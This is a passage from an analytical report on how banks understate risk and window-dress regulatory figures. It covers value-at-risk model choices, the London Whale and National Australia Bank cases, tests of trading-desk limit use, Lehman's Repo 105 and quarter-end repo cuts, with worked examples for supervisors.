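| Publishing only a one-day VaR, which the researchers scaled to ten days | 14% higher with the fullest adjustments | New rules forced some of the switches |
| More than the required one year of data | about 70% higher | Only one bank changed its choice |

These percentages are converted from the draft's logarithmic estimates, and the last one appears as 50% in the draft. Either way, that estimate deserves little weight because Morgan Stanley was the only bank that changed between more and less than the minimum, so the comparison is almost entirely between different banks. Trading makes up an unusually large part of the business of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which are both in the group with longer histories, and adjusting for total assets does not remove that difference.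 Banks with longer histories also had more exceptions, which is odd if longer histories make a model more cautious.

The ten-day result is also hard to interpret because the researchers classified banks by what they disclosed, and a bank can publish a one-day figure for investors while using something else for capital. From 2013, US banks also had to calculate a ten-day VaR explicitly, so some banks that appeared to move to a laxer method were complying with a rule. In *Risk Modelling*, a 2019 abstract of the project, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova had interpreted these two choices the opposite way, as ones that let distressed banks report lower or less accurate VaR.

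The evidence on Monte Carlo simulation is firmer. Banks using it reported higher VaR and, in comparisons within the same bank, had about 55% fewer exceptions. A more cautious model should produce both results.

The draft's figure that low-equity banks are 30% less likely to make the conservative choice is for a bank whose equity ratio is almost two-thirds lower. For a fall in equity from 6% to 4% of assets, the same estimates imply a drop of between 8 and 14 percentage points, depending on the choice studied and the adjustments made. The direction is consistent across the main tests, but in an alternative version better suited to yes-or-no choices, the estimate for the ten-day method within individual banks changed sign and became too imprecise to use.

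Banks also disclose when supervisors have approved a larger change to their models. Mariathasan and colleagues counted 252 such changes, about 60% of which lowered capital requirements. Weak banks were no more likely than strong ones to loosen their models, but they were less likely to tighten them. The same fall in equity from 6% to 4% went with a drop of about 5 percentage points in the chance of a tightening in any quarter, compared with an average chance of only 9%. The researchers infer that supervisors stop weak banks from adopting looser models. That may be right, but they observed only approvals, not applications, so it may also be that weak banks didn't apply.

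If that result holds, a supervisor who reviews only proposed changes will miss some underreporting, because a bank can lower its figure over time by leaving an outdated model in place. More supervision seems to help with some choices. In countries with more supervisors per bank, low equity was less strongly linked to the simulation method and the length of history, but more strongly linked to the ten-day method.

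### Asking several banks to measure the same thing

A supervisor can normally learn little about two banks' models by comparing their VaR figures, because the banks hold different positions. In a comparison test, the supervisor gives each bank the same imaginary portfolio and asks for the VaR figure that its approved model produces.

The Basel Committee ran such a test with 15 large banks in *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013). For the most diversified portfolio, the capital implied by the banks' answers ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million. Some of that gap arose because supervisors had set different multipliers for different banks. A second round later that year used more complex positions, and the banks disagreed more. The European Banking Authority now runs a similar exercise regularly. In a recent round with 50 lenders, its measure of spread across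 the middle half of banks averaged 14% for share portfolios and 16% for interest-rate portfolios, and was higher for currencies, commodities and credit.

These exercises show that banks' figures differ, but not that they are biased towards lower capital, because some bank has to be lowest even if all are honest. The highest figure could also be the wrong one. To find a bias, a researcher has to check whether the low figures come from the banks that gain most from them.

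Suppose two banks have lent to the same 20 companies, and each bank estimates each company's chance of default. Bank A has ample capital and Bank B has little. If their disagreements were random, B would have the lower estimate on 12 or more of the 20 loans about 25% of the time, so 12 would be weak evidence that B was underreporting risk. B would have the lower estimate on 15 or more only 2% of the time.

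Even 15 might reflect a lasting difference in method. The evidence would be stronger if B's estimates were 10% below A's while both banks were strong and 25% below after B lost capital. A difference in method can explain the 10% gap, but B would need another explanation for why it widened.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, applied this idea to syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one borrower. Each bank estimates the risk separately, so the researchers could compare estimates for the same loan. Banks with less capital tended to give lower ones. Mariathasan and colleagues add that, in that study, the estimates of highly indebted banks contained little information about loan prices. Interest rates also reflect what lenders think of a borrower, so if a bank truly believed a borrower was safer, one would expect that belief to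 affect what it charged.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used German data from the years when banks were moving their loans from fixed capital charges to internal models. Loans already under the models had lower reported risk than loans still under the fixed charges, yet they defaulted more often and carried higher interest rates. The study compares similar loans under two rules rather than several opinions about one loan, but it comes closer to showing what the banks knew. A bank that charges more for a loan it reports as safer seems to have information that is missing from its report.

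Both loan studies therefore show bias in banks' estimates, whereas the hypothetical portfolios show only how much room there is for it. It would be a mistake to assume the bias is the same size on trading desks, because a VaR can be compared with losses every day, while a default estimate can go untested for years.

### Positions chosen for the model's mistakes

A trader usually cannot change the risk model, but can choose positions to suit it. Ju and Pearson (1998), in *Using Value-at-Risk to Control Risk Taking*, described how this produces a low figure even when the model is unbiased and the risk department is honest:

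1. The model estimates volatilities and correlations from past prices. Some of the estimates come out too high and others too low.
2. A trader who follows the market closely often knows which are which. For example, the trader may know that a company has just changed its business in a way that the past year's prices do not reflect.
3. The trader buys what the model underrates and avoids what it overrates.
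4. The errors would have roughly cancelled in a portfolio picked for other reasons. Now most of them point the same way, and the VaR is too low.

Correlations offer the most room for this. Suppose two shares each have a daily volatility of 1%, and the model estimates their correlation at 0.95 from the past year. The trader knows that the companies have grown apart and that 0.90 is now correct. The trader buys one share and sells the same amount of the other short, meaning that the desk borrows the shares, sells them and must later buy them back. The standard deviation of the pair, as a share of the amount on each side, is

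volatility × √(2 × (1 − correlation))

The model gives 0.316%, and the accurate figure is 0.447%. With a VaR limit of $2.33 million, the trader can hold $316 million on each side. An error of 0.05 in one correlation therefore lets the trader exceed the limit by 41%, with an accurate VaR of $3.29 million. Losses would exceed the reported figure on 5% of days instead of 1%. Backtesting this desk alone would soon reveal that, but backtesting the bank's total might not.

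No inside knowledge is necessary, as Ju and Pearson also point out. A trader who uses the model's own estimates to look for a low-risk portfolio will tend to select whatever the model has underrated by accident. A standard statistical result shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a trader divides a fixed sum among *N* shares to get the lowest estimated variance, using *T* days of data, and returns are normal, independent from day to day and zero on average. Relative to the lowest variance that anyone could achieve with perfect knowledge,

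average estimated variance = (*T* − *N* + 1) ÷ *T*

average true variance = (*T* − 1) ÷ (*T* − *N*)

With 50 shares and 250 days, these are 0.80 and 1.25. The square root of their ratio is 0.80, so the VaR is about 20% too low. It is about 4% too low with 10 shares and about 40% too low with 100. The figure for 50 shares happens to match the understatement that Begley and colleagues inferred for weak banks, but here the understatement is unintentional.

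Ju and Pearson tried three assumptions about what the trader wants and found that VaR was too low under all of them, sometimes by a very large amount. They suggest using the pattern of these errors to correct the figure. For the 50 shares, a risk manager would multiply the VaR by about 1.24. But the right correction depends on how the trader chose the portfolio. A desk that holds every share in an index needs almost no correction, while the pair trader's VaR needs to be multiplied by 1.41. A cap on the total size of the desk's positions would avoid having to guess how the trader chose them, since the pair trade involves $632 million of shares however safe the model makes it look.

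### JPMorgan's new model in January 2012

In the "London Whale" case, JPMorgan switched to a model that halved its risk figure while it was over its risk limit, and then lost about $6 billion. The losses came from its chief investment office (CIO), which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. The CIO's London team also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. The team's positions were so large that other traders nicknamed one of its members the London Whale.

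The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed most of the following sequence in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The VaR figures are 95% VaRs, so losses should exceed them on 1 day in 20.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2011 | The bank tells the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total that determines required capital |
| Mid-January 2012 | The CIO's positions push the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million, and managers raise the limit temporarily to $140 million |
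| 27–30 January | A new model takes effect, and the CIO's VaR falls from $132 million to $66 million |
| End of March | The credit portfolio reaches $157 billion in net face value, up from $51 billion at the start of the year |
| 10 May | The bank discloses a loss of about $2 billion, returns to the old model and restates the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million |
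| 13 July | The bank puts the loss at $5.8 billion |

The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that work on the new model had begun in 2011, before the breach. It said that staff at the CIO believed the old model overstated the portfolio's risk, and that new capital rules called for a better one. It also found that the breach had increased the pressure to approve the model, and that this may have made reviewers more willing to overlook its flaws.

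One flaw was that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports the task force's finding that a formula error had lowered the VaR. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 104, the correct result is 4 ÷ 102, or 3.9%, but the spreadsheet gives 4 ÷ 204, or 2.0%. The error halves every movement, so markets look half as volatile as they are.

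*JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss* says the task force traced the losses to a misguided attempt to cut risk-weighted assets while keeping the business profitable. Selling the positions would have been costly, so the traders added others meant to offset them, and the portfolio grew. On this account, the low VaR removed an obstacle to the trades but did not cause them. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), JPMorgan Chase also accepted wider blame, calling the CIO's "judgment, execution and escalation" in the first quarter poor.

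Managers had another warning in February, when a separate measure of what the credit portfolio could lose in a very bad year rose to $6.3 billion, close to the eventual loss. According to the subcommittee, a senior risk manager at the CIO dismissed the figure as "garbage".

None of this proves that anyone deliberately reported a false figure. The spreadsheet error looks like a real mistake, and plans for the model predated the breach. But if the error had doubled the VaR instead of halving it, the CIO would have been far over its limit, and someone would probably have looked for the cause at once. Because the error helped the CIO stay within its limit, nobody had the same reason to look. A bank that checks high risk figures more carefully than low ones will end up with figures that are too low, even if every mistake is honest.

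### Questions to ask when a model changes near a limit

- When did work on the new model begin, and who asked for it? An early start makes an innocent explanation more likely, but the reviewer should also ask whether approval sped up once the limit became tight.
- What do the old and new models give for the same positions on the same day? Without both figures, nobody can tell a change of model from a reduction in risk.
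- Did managers reset the limit? If the new model gives half the old figure, a limit of $100 million under the old model corresponds to $50 million under the new one. A desk that keeps the $100 million limit can double its positions.
- Which desks get the new model? A real improvement should also be worth having at desks with room to spare, and at some of them it should raise the figure.
- Do other measures agree? The total size of the positions and the loss in a severe scenario should not be rising while VaR falls.
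- How would the new model have performed over the past few months?

The reviewer can answer the last question quickly when the gap between the models is as large as JPMorgan's. A 95% VaR should have about 3 exceptions in 60 days. If the old model was accurate and the new one gives half its figure, normally distributed losses would exceed the new VaR on about 20% of days, or 12 times in 60. If the days are independent, the chance of 3 or fewer exceptions would be under 0.1%. The reviewer should run this test on days the modellers did not use to build the model, and on the positions the desk held at the time.

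## Reading how close trading desks run to their limits

How often a desk is tempted to understate its VaR depends on how close it runs to its limit. In data from US banks, most desks run far below their limits, contrary to the common belief that traders take all the risk their managers allow. If that belief were correct, most desks would sit just under their limits and always have a reason to understate their VaR.

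### How a pile-up would show

Suppose a supervisor records how much of its limit each of many desks is using every evening, then draws a histogram, a bar chart that counts the desk-days (one desk on one day) in each range. If desks ignored their limits, the bar heights would change smoothly from one range to the next, even at 100%. If desks grew until they reached their limits and then stopped, the histogram would show a tall bar just below 100% and a gap just above it. The numbers below are invented.

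| Limit use | Desk-days on a smooth curve | Desk-days with a pile-up |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 90% | 72 | 70 |
| 90% to 95% | 61 | 63 |
| 95% to 100% | 52 | 110 |
| 100% to 105% | 44 | 12 |
| 105% to 110% | 38 | 12 |

A density test checks whether a break like this is larger than chance would produce. The researcher fits one smooth curve to the counts below the limit and another to the counts above it, then compares their heights at 100%. A cruder test uses only the table. The smooth curve has 96 desk-days within five points of the limit, 54% of them below it. With the pile-up there are 122 such days. At the same 54% share, about 66 of them would be below the limit, but 110 are. If the days are independent, the excess of about 44 is eight standard deviations.

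Days at the same desk are rarely independent. A desk that holds one position for a month contributes about 20 nearly identical trading days, which should count as closer to one observation than to 20.

Changes in limits can also distort the test. Suppose a desk's VaR reaches $2.6 million under a limit of $2.5 million, and its managers raise the limit to $3 million the same day. The desk's limit use drops from 104% to 87%, and the breach disappears from the histogram. Li, Petrasek and Tian (2025), in *Risk-averse Dealers in a Risk-free Market*, deal with this by dividing each day's VaR by the previous day's limit.

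### Restraint and a managed figure can look alike

Limits are meant to stop desks from taking more risk, so a cluster of desks just below their limits may simply mean that the limits work. The histogram can put an honest desk and a less honest one in the same bar. Suppose a client wants to sell another $20 million of shares to the desk that holds $100 million and has a VaR limit of $2.5 million. An honest desk could buy the shares and sell $13 million of them to someone else before the evening, leaving its VaR at $2.49 million, or 99.6% of the limit. A less honest desk could keep all $120 million and enter a volatility of 0.89% instead of 1%, which would give a reported VaR of $2.48 million, or 99.4% of the limit.

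A supervisor with enough days of data can tell the two desks apart by their later losses. The honest desk's losses exceed its VaR on 1% of days, and the other desk's on 1.9%. Over 1,000 desk-days in that bar, honest desks should have about 10 exceptions, give or take 3, while desks that understated their volatility should have about 19. The supervisor should therefore calculate the exception rate separately for each range of limit use. If it is near 1% for desks at half their limits and near 2% for desks just under them, restraint alone is a poor explanation. The supervisor can also compare the size of the desks' holdings, since only the honest desk gave up $13 million of shares.

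The absence of a pile-up just below the limit doesn't show that desks are reporting accurately either. If the desk with $120 million of shares enters a volatility of 0.8%, as in the original example, its reported limit use is 90%, not 99%. Desks that understate VaR by a fifth whenever they would breach their limits would report limit use scattered between about 80% and 100%, which would be much harder to spot than a cluster near 100%.

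### Most US desks use about a quarter of their limits

The 1,114 desks that Bräuning and colleagues study make markets, meaning they buy from and sell to clients and earn the difference between the two prices. Li and colleagues use the same regulatory filings from 2015 to March 2023 to look more closely at 18 desks that make markets in Treasuries (US government bonds) at 10 large banks.

| Limit use | Desks in all markets, each at its own typical level (Bräuning and colleagues) | Treasury desks, day by day (Li and colleagues) |
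|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 11% | 16% |
| Median | 25% | 26% |
| Upper quartile | 37% | 40% |

Nine in ten desks typically use less than half of their VaR limit. Usage exceeds two-thirds of the limit in just over 5% of desk-months. These data do not show that trading desks in general cluster just under their limits.

They do not rule out a smaller pile-up among the few desks that do run close to their limits. Bräuning and colleagues' published histogram ends at about 80%, so it omits the range needed for a density test. But 5% of the roughly 39,000 desk-months in the data is nearly 2,000, and the underlying records are daily, so supervisors have enough observations to run the test.

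The low figures are unlikely to come from desks that are at their limits and understating their risk. To report using 25% of its limit, such a desk would have to understate its VaR by three-quarters. Under a normal distribution, its losses would then exceed the reported VaR on about 28% of days. US banks have usually had fewer of these exceptions than accurate models should produce, so widespread understatement on that scale is unlikely. A 20% understatement is much easier to hide, but it would only lower the reported figure from 31% to 25%.

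A more likely reason for the spare room is that VaR rises with volatility even when the desk doesn't trade. A desk at 80% of its limit reaches it once volatility rises by a quarter, while a desk at 25% doesn't reach it until volatility quadruples. Clients may also place large orders at any time, and a desk with no room has to turn them away.

Limits are also hard to raise at short notice. A Treasury desk's limit stayed the same from one day to the next 99.5% of the time. US rules require banks to have written procedures for approving any trade that exceeds a desk's limit, and to analyse and independently review any increase in the limit. Compliance staff at large banks told Li and colleagues informally that their banks impose substantial fines for breaches. Traders who face fines have a reason to stay well below the limit, but also to underreport their risk when they are about to exceed it.

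The models in these papers treat this differently. Li and colleagues offer a simple one in which a trader cares only about expected profit and faces a hard ceiling on VaR. Taken literally, that trader would use the whole limit every day, which these desks plainly don't do. Bräuning and colleagues instead give the desk a benefit from unused room, equal to a constant *λ* times the logarithm of the unused limit. The cost of using one more dollar of VaR is then

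*λ* ÷ unused limit

Under a limit of $2.5 million, the unused part is $1.25 million at 50% use and $0.25 million at 90%, so the last dollar costs five times as much at 90%. A desk facing that cost slows down long before it reaches the limit, which fits the data better. Bräuning and Stein similarly warn in *The Effect of Primary Dealer Constraints on Intermediation in the Treasury Market* that a bank's preferred VaR may be well away from its limit, so limit use alone may not show how constrained the bank is.

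### Treasury desks shed real positions

If limits restrain desks, positions should shrink after limit use rises. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing each Treasury desk's limit use with the change in its positions over the following days, after adjusting for the desk's average and for whatever affected all desks that day. They measured net positions (the difference between bonds owned and bonds sold short) and gross positions (the sum of the two).

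| Position | Next day | After one week | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net, bonds only | −2.1% | −3.9% | −4.7% |
| Net, bonds and derivatives | −3.1% | −6.1% | −7.7% |
| Gross, bonds only | −0.5% | −1.4% | −2.1% |

The table gives the effect of doubling limit use. The figures in the paper's text are about 1.4 times as large because the researchers read a logarithmic estimate as the effect of doubling, but the natural logarithm of limit use rises by only 0.69 when use doubles. The pattern is the same either way. Net positions respond more than gross ones, as they should, because bonds owned and bonds sold short largely cancel out in VaR.

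Desks routinely sell down their inventory, which probably accounts for part of the effect in these estimates. A desk that buys a large block of bonds from a client has a higher VaR that evening, and it will try to sell the bonds over the next few days whether or not it has a limit. The researchers also sorted days by how high a desk's limit use was compared with its own past year. Over two weeks, desks in the top quarter of their usual range cut net bond positions by about 7.5% more than desks in the bottom quarter. But desks in the second-lowest quarter, which were not close to their limits, also cut positions by about 6% more than those in the bottom quarter.

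To get around this, Li and colleagues looked at days when a bank changed the limits of desks other than the Treasury desk. These changes tend to coincide with changes in the Treasury desk's limit, but they shouldn't depend on what that desk has just bought. Using only the variation in limit use that these changes predict, they found that a doubling of limit use reduced net bond positions by about 16% over a week. This estimate is much larger than the basic one, but also much less precise. A bank that cuts limits everywhere may also be telling its Treasury traders to take less risk, in which case the 16% includes the effect of that instruction.

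March 2020 provides a clearer test. As the pandemic reached Western markets, investors rushed to sell Treasuries, volatility jumped, and average limit use at these desks rose from its usual level of about 30% to nearly 100%. On Friday, March 13, individual desks were using between 15% and 108% of their limits. The following Monday, the Federal Reserve began buying Treasuries in large daily auctions, which gave the desks a buyer.

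Li and colleagues matched the auction results to transaction records to identify which banks had sold. Desks with above-median limit use on March 13 later cut their positions more than other desks did. In March, a bank with twice the limit use was about 9 percentage points more likely to sell to the Federal Reserve on a given day, after adjusting for the bank and the day. From April to June, the difference was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over the whole period, banks with higher limit use also accepted slightly lower prices, and the discount was largest on bonds with at least ten years to run, which add the most to VaR. A bank with twice the limit use also bought about 10% less from clients.

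These were real sales to an outside buyer, and the sellers gave up money to make them. A desk that could lower its VaR for free by adjusting the model would have had less reason to sell. The episode is good evidence that limits change what desks hold, even in a crisis, when a low VaR is most valuable. It doesn't show that every desk's VaR was accurate, since a desk could sell some bonds and still understate the risk of the rest.

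### Limits that give way

Currency desks behave in broadly the same way. In *Dealer Risk Limits and Currency Returns*, Barbiero, Bräuning and colleagues (2024) studied 167 desks at 11 banks. They isolated changes in limits that were not predictable from a desk's past limits, its past limit use or bank-wide changes. When limits unexpectedly tightened by one standard deviation, banks' exposure to foreign currencies fell by about 9%, although this estimate is only marginally significant. The gap between buying and selling prices widened by 6% to 7%, so clients paid more to trade.

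They also found that heavier limit use tends to come before an increase in the limit. This makes the histogram harder to interpret, because a desk can end up further below its limit without selling anything. Bräuning and colleagues see the same sequence across all markets. When expected stock market volatility rises, desks' VaR rises first and their limits rise some weeks later.

Managers raise limits more often in a crisis. A Treasury desk's limit normally had a 0.29% chance of rising on a given day, or about 6% over a month of 22 trading days. In March 2020 the chance was 3% a day, or roughly even odds over a month. Anderson, McArthur and Wang (2022) likewise found in *Internal Risk Limits of Dealers and Corporate Bond Market Making* that banks eased limits for corporate bond desks that month, but by less than risk had grown.

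Raising a limit in a crisis may be sensible, since clients need someone to buy what they are selling. It also gives a desk an honest alternative to underreporting its VaR. A reviewer who finds that a desk's limit use has fallen should therefore ask whether the position shrank, the limit rose or the model changed. Traders and industry specialists told Barbiero and colleagues that limits often change because the bank has recalibrated its VaR method, so a limit can rise at the same time as the model changes.

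### Gaps in the usage figures

Li and colleagues point out that a quirk in a bank's VaR method affects both the VaR and the limit, as long as managers set the limit using the same method. A model that is always 20% too low therefore doesn't distort the ratio of VaR to limit. But the ratio is distorted if a desk understates its VaR only when it nears the limit, or if the model changes and the limit doesn't, as in the London Whale case.

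They also checked the reported figures against a VaR that they estimated themselves from each desk's daily profits and from market volatility. The correlation was 0.55. Once they allowed each desk its own average level, their estimate explained 72% of the variation in reported VaR. This is evidence against large errors in timing, but allowing each desk its own level hides any constant understatement. The same data could be used to test for strategic understatement, by checking whether reported VaR falls relative to the outside estimate as a desk approaches its limit.

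Monthly figures hide short peaks. A desk that spends 20 days at 25% of its limit and one day at 105% averages 29% for the month. Bräuning and colleagues start from daily data but report each desk's limit use by month, so a brief approach to the limit may not show up.

Banks report limit use at the end of the day, so the daily figures miss changes during the day. A desk could be at 300% of its limit at noon and 30% by evening. This matters most for market makers. Bräuning and colleagues find that they earn most of their profit on positions they opened that same day, so much of the risk behind that profit may be missing from the daily figures.

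The VaR limit may also not be the one constraining a desk. Of the 18 Treasury desks, 11 also have a limit on how much they can lose when interest rates move by a hundredth of a percentage point, and a desk at 30% of its VaR limit can be nearly at this other limit. Li and colleagues estimate that both limits affected net positions, with VaR limits having the larger effect.

Finally, the data cover market-making desks at large US banks years after the 2008 crisis, and the traders know that supervisors receive the figures. These desks earn money mainly by trading with clients, so they don't aim to use their whole limit. A desk that bets on market moves with the bank's own money has more reason to take all the risk it can. The low usage in these data is therefore weak evidence of how close hedge funds, or the desks that ran up large losses before 2008, came to their limits.

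### Positions and losses outside the records

A desk that hides positions can appear anywhere in the histogram. Suppose a trader owns $150 million of shares and enters a fictitious sale of $50 million. The records then show a $100 million position with a VaR of $2.33 million, or 93% of the limit. The real VaR is $3.49 million, or 140% of the limit.

Counting exceptions will not expose this trader. The bank revalues the fictitious sale every day along with the real shares, so the recorded profits and losses are those of a $100 million position, and the recorded losses exceed the recorded VaR on 1% of days. If share prices fall by 10%, the desk loses $15 million but records a loss of $10 million, because the fictitious sale shows a $5 million gain that nobody will pay. The bank can discover the fictitious sale by asking the supposed buyer to confirm it, or by comparing its records with the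 cash and shares it holds.

In January 2004, National Australia Bank (NAB) discovered hidden losses on its currency options desk, where four traders had lost A$360 million. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a set price, and its value can be hard to check from outside the desk. NAB hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to investigate, and The Irish Times' *NAB traders exploited loopholes* outlines its findings. The desk's exposure to the US dollar rose sharply in late 2003, the dollar fell, and the traders went undetected for up to three months.

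They did so by exploiting loopholes in the bank's own options trading system, according to Finextra's *NAB purges staff as PwC rogue trading report slams systems and culture*. Irish Examiner's *"Weakness in control procedures at NAB" says PWC* reports that NAB said they used these weaknesses to hide losses and protect their bonuses. The bank first announced a loss of A$185 million. A week later it added A$175 million from revaluing the desk's positions, according to East & Partners' *NAB confirms $360 million FX loss* (2004). Nearly half of the loss therefore emerged only when someone outside the desk repriced the positions.

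The four traders routinely breached their risk limits, according to *Report damns NAB's internal controls while regulator demands changes*, and the limit reports showed it. A histogram of limit use would often have put the desk above 100%, even while its losses stayed hidden. PwC also found warning signals inside the bank and from regulators and other firms in the market.

The breaches had few consequences because of how NAB handled them. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), the country's banking supervisor, found that the bank had no formal policy for dealing with limit breaches and that it was unclear who had the authority to make a desk reduce its risk. The Treasurer (2004) notes that this happened despite an extensive risk management hierarchy. Junior employees eventually raised the alarm.

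APRA withdrew NAB's permission to use its internal models for market risk capital, partly because the VaR for the currency options book was inaccurate, according to *NAB releases Apra report*. The breaches therefore don't show how much risk the desk was really running. Managers who distrust a risk figure can also blame the model for every breach, including the real ones.

In March 2004, Catherine Walter, a member of NAB's board, wrote to her colleagues that they could not present PwC's work as an independent report. The Parliament of Australia later published her letter. APRA carried out its own inquiry, and its criticisms of the bank's controls do not rely solely on PwC's work. APRA gave NAB until April 30 to produce a formal policy on risk limits, and kept the desk closed to corporate clients and to trading on the bank's own account until APRA had approved new limits.

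## Comparing reporting dates with the days between them

Unlike desk limits, several rules for whole banks use figures from the last day of a quarter or year. Banks know those dates in advance, so they can shrink their balance sheets for a few days to make the figures look better. To detect this window dressing, a supervisor has to compare figures from the reporting date with those from ordinary days.

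### One repo book over a quarter-end

The leverage ratio is a bank's capital divided by its total exposure, which is roughly everything it has lent or invested plus some commitments not on its balance sheet. The international minimum is 3%. The ratio does not depend on how risky each asset is, so a safe loan needs as much capital as a risky one of the same size.

Suppose a bank has €36 billion of capital and €1,000 billion of exposure, including €200 billion that it lends through repos, most of which fall due the next day. The bank funds these loans by borrowing through other repos and keeps a margin of 0.1% a year. Just before the quarter-end, it lets half of the loans lapse and repays the matching borrowing. Five trading days later, it resumes that lending.

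| Day | Repo lending | Total exposure | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before quarter-end | €200 billion | €1,000 billion | 3.6% |
| Quarter-end | €100 billion | €900 billion | 4.0% |
| Two weeks after quarter-end | €200 billion | €1,000 billion | 3.6% |

The 4.0% leverage ratio is correct for the reporting date, but using average exposure over the quarter's 63 trading days gives 3.63%. The bank gives up about €2 million of margin by not lending €100 billion for five trading days. To report 4.0% without reducing its lending, it would need another €4 billion of capital. In Hennessy and Goodhart's terms, repo is an input that costs very little to shift.

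According to the European Central Bank blog post *Closing the blinds on banks' window dressing* (2024), several banks' leverage ratios differed by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points between the quarter-end and the quarterly average, and one bank's differed by 0.9. If a bank's capital did not change, dividing its average ratio by its quarter-end ratio gives an estimate of its exposure on the reporting date as a share of its average exposure. For a bank that reports 5.0% and averages 4.6%, exposure on the reporting date was 8% below its average.

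### Lehman's Repo 105

Lehman Brothers made its balance sheet look smaller at the end of a quarter by booking some of its repos as sales, according to a 2010 report by Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court. In an ordinary repo, the borrower hands over securities worth perhaps $102 for every $100 of cash and promises to buy them back. The securities stay on its balance sheet because the transaction is a loan. Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 and used the larger margin to justify booking the loan as a sale. This removed the securities from its balance sheet, and Lehman used the cash to repay other debts. A few days into the next quarter, it borrowed again and took the securities back.

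Lehman removed about $39 billion of assets in this way at the end of its 2007 financial year, $49 billion a quarter later and $50 billion at the end of May 2008. Its preferred measure of leverage was net assets divided by equity, so a lower number made the bank look safer. In May 2008 it reported 12.1, but the figure would have been 13.9 without Repo 105. Valukas concluded that Lehman had not disclosed the practice and had given a materially misleading picture of its finances.

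The bank in the first example actually had €100 billion less out on loan at the quarter-end, but Lehman had to take its securities back within days, so its figure was misleading even for the reporting date. That makes Repo 105 closer to hiding positions than to ordinary window dressing. Comparing reporting dates with the days between them would still have helped expose it, because Lehman used it most heavily at quarter-ends.

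### How far repo falls

Bassi, Behn and colleagues (2023) used daily records of individual transactions to track euro-area banks' repo lending and borrowing. *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework* (Torstensson and Welz, 2023) describes the timing that Bassi and colleagues found.

| | Quarter-end | Year-end |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in repo volume | 12.5% | 25% |
| When banks start cutting | 2 to 3 days before | 6 to 7 days before |
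| Time until volume recovers | more than 7 days | more than 10 days |

Torstensson and Welz also looked at quarterly reports from 22 large euro-area banks. Since 2015 the banks' combined repos had fallen by as much as €325 billion at a year-end.

The same pattern appears in the United States, mostly because of foreign banks. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, cite Munyan's estimate that non-US banks withdraw an average of $170 billion from the US repo market at each quarter-end. Munyan also found effects on bond markets and on money market funds, which lend much of their cash through repos and have to place it elsewhere when the banks withdraw.

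### Perhaps customers simply want less

Activity may fall at the end of December for reasons unrelated to bank regulation, such as traders going on holiday. Retail Banker International's *big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* points out that non-financial companies may also window-dress their accounts. If a manufacturer repays a loan so that its accounts show less debt, its bank's exposure falls without the bank doing anything.

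A useful test compares banks that trade in the same market under different rules. Aldasoro, Ehlers and Eren could do this because the European Union (EU) let banks calculate their leverage ratio from quarter-end positions, while some other countries made banks average their daily positions. If customers wanted less repo at the quarter-end, both groups should have lost business. Naylor and colleagues report that the EU banks withdrew significantly more than the others. The two groups' customers may have differed somewhat, but it is hard to see why their needs would differ only at quarter-ends.

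Prices are weaker evidence. According to Torstensson and Welz, average interest rates on euro repos drop by 1.5 to 2 percentage points at year-end. If cash investors had less to lend, rates should rise, so the drop suggests that banks are turning cash away. But rates would also drop if borrowers wanted less cash, which is another version of the objection.

Seasonal demand probably explains part of the year-end fall, and less of the falls at other quarter-ends. Torstensson and Welz argue that a misleading year-end figure is undesirable whatever the cause. A supervisor can stop measuring a bank on its least typical day without knowing the bank's motive, though it would need to know the motive to accuse the bank of gaming the rule.

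### A score with steps in it

The largest banks face a second rule that depends on year-end figures. A global systemically important bank (G-SIB) is one whose failure could threaten the whole financial system, so it must hold extra capital, called a surcharge. The Basel Committee scores large banks on 13 indicators, including size, cross-border lending and derivatives. For each indicator, it calculates a bank's share of the total for a sample of about 75 banks. The score is the weighted average of these shares in hundredths of a percentage point, so an average share of 2.3% gives a score of 230.

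| Score | Surcharge, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130 to 229 | 1.0% |
| 230 to 329 | 1.5% |
| 330 to 429 | 2.0% |
| 430 to 529 | 2.5% |
| 530 to 629 | 3.5% |

Suppose a bank with €600 billion of risk-weighted assets scored 226 last year and has grown enough to score 233 this year. Crossing the threshold at 230 would raise its capital requirement by €3 billion. The bank has €24 trillion of over-the-counter derivatives (contracts agreed directly between two parties), and the banks in the sample have €600 trillion in total. These are notional amounts, the sums used to calculate payments, and are far larger than what anyone could realistically lose.

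The bank's share of derivatives is 4%, or 400 points, and the indicator has a weight of one-fifteenth, so derivatives contribute 26.7 points to its score. If the bank alone cuts them by 20% for the year-end, they contribute 21.5 points. Its score falls to about 228, and it avoids the €3 billion. (The saving would really be somewhat larger, because derivatives also enter other indicators.)

Scores are relative, so a bank's score can rise even if the bank changes nothing. If every other bank cuts its derivatives by 9% and this one does not, its contribution rises from 26.7 points to 29.2. Torstensson and Welz note that a bank may therefore window-dress just to stop its score from rising.

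Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik recalculated EU banks' scores using data from the quarter-ends on either side of the year-end. They estimated that between 2014 and 2020, up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements than they would have had if scored on those dates, and that three of them avoided being named G-SIBs. The estimate does not separate year-end falls caused by banks from those caused by their customers.

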